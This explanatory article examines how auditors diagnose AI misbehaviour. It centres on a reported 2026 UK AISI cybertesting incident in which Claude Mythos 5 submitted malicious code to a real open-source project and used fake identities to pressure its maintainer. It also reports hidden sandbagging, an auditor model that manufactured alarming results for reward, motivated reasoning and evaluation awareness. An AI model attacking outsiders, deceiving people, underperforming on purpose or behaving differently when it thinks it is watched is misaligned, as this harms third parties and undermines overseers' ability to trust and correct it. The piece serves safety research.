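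The difference could also go the other way, since researchers can train a model to hide things more thoroughly than it would by accident. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team built models that concealed their abilities, and a second team classified only two of five models correctly, even with its best tools. Concealment seems to account for much of the difficulty. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an AI investigator identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it, and accused neither of two harmless models.

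Every model in *AuditBench* had something to find, and an investigator who knows that will keep looking until it has an answer. This can lead it to manufacture results, as an AI investigator learned to do in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) when it was rewarded for alarming ones. After Rosu and Wang added harmless models to its training and had a judge compare its investigations in pairs, it rarely accused such models.

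Most models that people want to understand are unlike these, because nobody wrote down a goal for them in advance. For instance, when a model attacked a real software project during a British safety test in July 2026, investigators had no hidden document to find and no known answer to check their guesses against.

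## The model that attacked a real project: did it think the target was imaginary?

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI models can break into computer networks by having them try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In the most serious run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project that had no part in the exercise, and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. Nobody accepted the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that it caused no real-world harm.

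The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of its 43 runs.

### Why the attack fits both explanations

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if the institute had invented them. Perhaps it believed they were invented and would not have harmed a real person. Or perhaps it gave so little weight to the harm that it would have attacked them even if it had believed they were real.

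Suppose the model values finishing the exercise at 1 and avoiding harm to a real person at *h*, and thinks the maintainer is real with probability *p*. It will attack if *p* × *h* is less than 1. The product is 0.5 when *p* is 0.01 and *h* is 50, and also when *p* is 1 and *h* is 0.5. So a model that is nearly sure nobody will get hurt does the same thing as one that knows somebody will but cares little about it.

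Even the model's lies fit both explanations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty". But deceiving a character in an exercise can be part of the exercise, so how dishonest the model was depends partly on whether it thought it was deceiving a real person.

A third possibility is that the model's wish to finish the exercise affected what it believed about the maintainer. Each explanation requires a different remedy.

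| Explanation | What it should do when told that the maintainer is real | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| It thought the maintainer was imaginary, and would not harm a real person | Stop | Tell models clearly which targets are real |
| It gave the harm too little weight | Continue | Change what training rewards |
| It believed whatever let it continue | Find a reason to doubt what it was told, and continue | Train it to weigh evidence fairly, and don't rely on its reasoning to detect attacks |

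The institute didn't know at first which explanation was right. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the institute as unsure to what extent the model "believed it was in a fictional test scenario". Anthropic had been more confident about some earlier incidents in its own tests, saying that Claude apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September because it had relied only on what Claude said it believed.

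### Telling the model that the maintainer is real

We can separate the explanations by changing only the model's belief and seeing whether its behavior changes. If Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought the maintainer was imaginary, it should stop once it learns that he is real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried this for the institute. During a long task, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers took a summary from when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the model was on the live internet or that its attack would affect real people. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it about the maintainer. Another AI system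 simulated the responses to the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet.

The researchers tested each model with nine different numbers of clarifications, from none to 16, and ran each version 25 times, for a total of 225 runs per model. From about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that attacking was outside the exercise and would harm a real person, but it continued the attack just as often as before. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every run, although the researchers also counted preparing a further attack as continuing.

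Five of the six other models in the main comparison also often continued in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear in just three: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

In a final version, Järviniemi and colleagues kept the 16 clarifications and added a section ordering Mythos 5 not to attack the maintainer. The order stopped it in 22 of 25 runs, and it still attacked in the other 3. So the model could respond to the contents of the summary, but it responded much more to an order than to the information that a real person would be harmed.

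### Whether its belief really changed

This seems to show that Mythos 5 cared too little about the harm, but only if it believed what the summary said. Its answers suggest that it did at the start. The researchers also questioned it after every turn in the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, and as the attack went on, it said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. But another model reviewed the evidence from each run and found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, evidence for one in a single run, and no net evidence in the other six. The belief the researchers had changed may therefore have changed back before many of Mythos 5's later actions.

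Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the runs with attacks included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the others, the model may never have considered whether the target was real, so there may have been no belief to change.

The clarifications also changed more than one belief. One clarification was that nothing in the exercise used the project's software, so attacking it would not help the model get the data. A model that believed this and wanted only to finish the exercise should have tried something else, so indifference to harm doesn't fully explain the result either.

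A simpler explanation for some of the attacks is that the edited summary still listed further actions against the project among the next steps. Mythos 5 may have been following its own earlier plan, as someone might work through a to-do list without rereading the notes above it. This would also help explain why an explicit order, which directly contradicted the plan, worked better than the clarifications.

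The model's answers to questions may not reflect what guides it during a task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have affected its answers to direct questions differently from its behavior in long, difficult tasks. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use requires a model to rely on a belief when deciding what to do. Mythos 5 may represent the maintainer as a real person when someone asks about him, but not rely on that representation when choosing its next action.

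### Reasons that all point the same way

The researchers also collected models' reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated and identified 15 clearly invalid types. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested. In 90 percent of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project was a planted target, though many human programmers use such assistants. In 17 percent, it argued that a real exercise would never authorize an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer must belong to the exercise. This argument is circular because it assumes that the exercise called for the attack.

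All the invalid reasons Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and that conclusion would make it acceptable to continue. They take this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which the wish to finish a task influences what the model concludes. If they are right, we can't treat the model's belief and desire as independent causes of the attack, because the desire helped produce the belief.

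But a model might also err in one direction because it strongly expects cybersecurity exercises to be simulated. A person who has been through a hundred fire drills may ignore the smell of smoke without wanting to stay at her desk. The model gave more invalid reasons as the attack went on, which fits motivated reasoning better, since an expectation would not by itself grow stronger without new evidence.

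Anthropic found a similar pattern in another incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of programs during one of the company's tests. When researchers showed each piece of evidence from that incident to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in about 1 percent of its steps. The model could therefore recognize the evidence, but it had been wrongly told in its instructions that it had no internet access, so it had an innocent reason to start with the wrong belief.

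The model's stated beliefs also depended on how researchers asked about them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27 percent when researchers described the question as private. At one point it estimated a 5 percent chance that its target was real. When asked why it was continuing despite that chance, it lowered the estimate to 2 percent or less, though it had learned nothing new about the target.

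### When the truth did stop an attack

In the same incident, Anthropic changed what Mythos 5 saw just before it committed to uploading the software. Signs that the system was real raised the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent, but the model still took the harmful actions in about 45 percent of runs. Anthropic then added a line explicitly stating that the system was on the public internet and was not a replica. With this line, the model never uploaded the software by its original route, though in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so.

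This suggests that Mythos 5 gives harm some weight, but not enough to make it stop when the risk is small. If it continues when it thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the target is real, then 0.05 × *h* is less than 1, so *h* is less than 20. If it stops when it is certain that the target is real, *h* is more than 1, so it would mind harming a real person more than failing the exercise. The calculation assumes that its answer of 5 percent was sincere. If the true figure was 2 percent, *h* could be as high as 50.

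The institute's clarifications were also explicit but didn't stop the attack, and timing is one likely reason. Anthropic's line was in the latest output the model had seen before it committed to its plan, while the institute's clarifications were in a long summary of an attack already under way. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a reminder of which targets were allowed stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of runs when it came right before the next action, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) also reports that recognizing harm early made attacks less common, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

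Anthropic also examined attacks by two other models. These attacks seem to have had different causes, and changing the relevant belief did change the models' behavior. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise allowed it to attack the company, partly because the fictional target had the same name. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it had no permission. An internal research model had concluded that the whole internet was a replica. It stopped every time researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and never when they began it with a statement that the environment was simulated.

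### Newer models and awareness of tests

To see how common such attacks are, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, running each exercise several times. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave when it didn't.

| Model | Runs in which it tried | Main reason for not trying |
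|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the exercise or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the exercise or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the exercise or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the exercise or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the exercise or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

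Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 behaved equally well by this measure, but GPT-5.5 might have attacked if attacking had been easier. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89 percent of its runs it said, correctly, that the responses to its actions were fabricated. It may have attacked because it correctly believed that nobody was there, although the attacks still went beyond its instructions.

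The three newest Claude models in the table attacked far less than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while the institute can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognized a test. Mythos 5 considered the possibility that someone was testing its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2 percent of its runs, but the newer Claude models did so much more often.

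A model that doesn't want to harm anyone would refrain from attacking, and so would one that wants to pass the test. Awareness of the test can also distort the results, because a model may attack more than it would in real use if it thinks its target is simulated, and less if it thinks someone is judging its conduct.

Anthropic has some evidence for its view, since adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. But in its simulation of the earlier incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. Those two models did so only after correctly saying that the environment was simulated. They attacked in at most 1 percent of runs in the institute's exercises, and the higher rate in Anthropic's simulation suggests that this result may not carry over to other situations.

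Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested affected a choice in 43 percent of its audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 32 percent for Opus 5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). But the company said little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

### What would decide the question

A cleaner version of the replay would use two summaries that differed only in whether they described the maintainer as real or invented, and neither would list an attack among the next steps. Researchers could give the model a summary before it committed to a plan in some runs and afterward in others. They could also ask what it believed at each step, using separate copies of the run so that the questions didn't affect its behavior. If it attacked equally often with both summaries while continuing to say that the maintainer was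 real, a false belief would be a poor explanation for the attacks.

Researchers could measure how much the model minds harming someone it believes is real by offering it a slower, harmless way to finish the exercise and seeing how much extra work it would accept. They could test for motivated reasoning with an exercise that the model could finish only if a certain service were real. A model that believes whatever suits its task should accept weak evidence that the service is real, while one that expects simulations should keep doubting it.

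Researchers also need evidence from inside the model. Anthropic used a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. In 44 of the 234 steps in which Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tool produced a description suggesting that the surroundings were real. Anthropic considers this inconclusive because the tool's descriptions are sometimes made up. A more informative test would be to find an internal state that represents the target as real, strengthen it during the task, and see whether the attack stops. With the newer models, researchers could weaken the state that represents being tested and see whether the attacks return.
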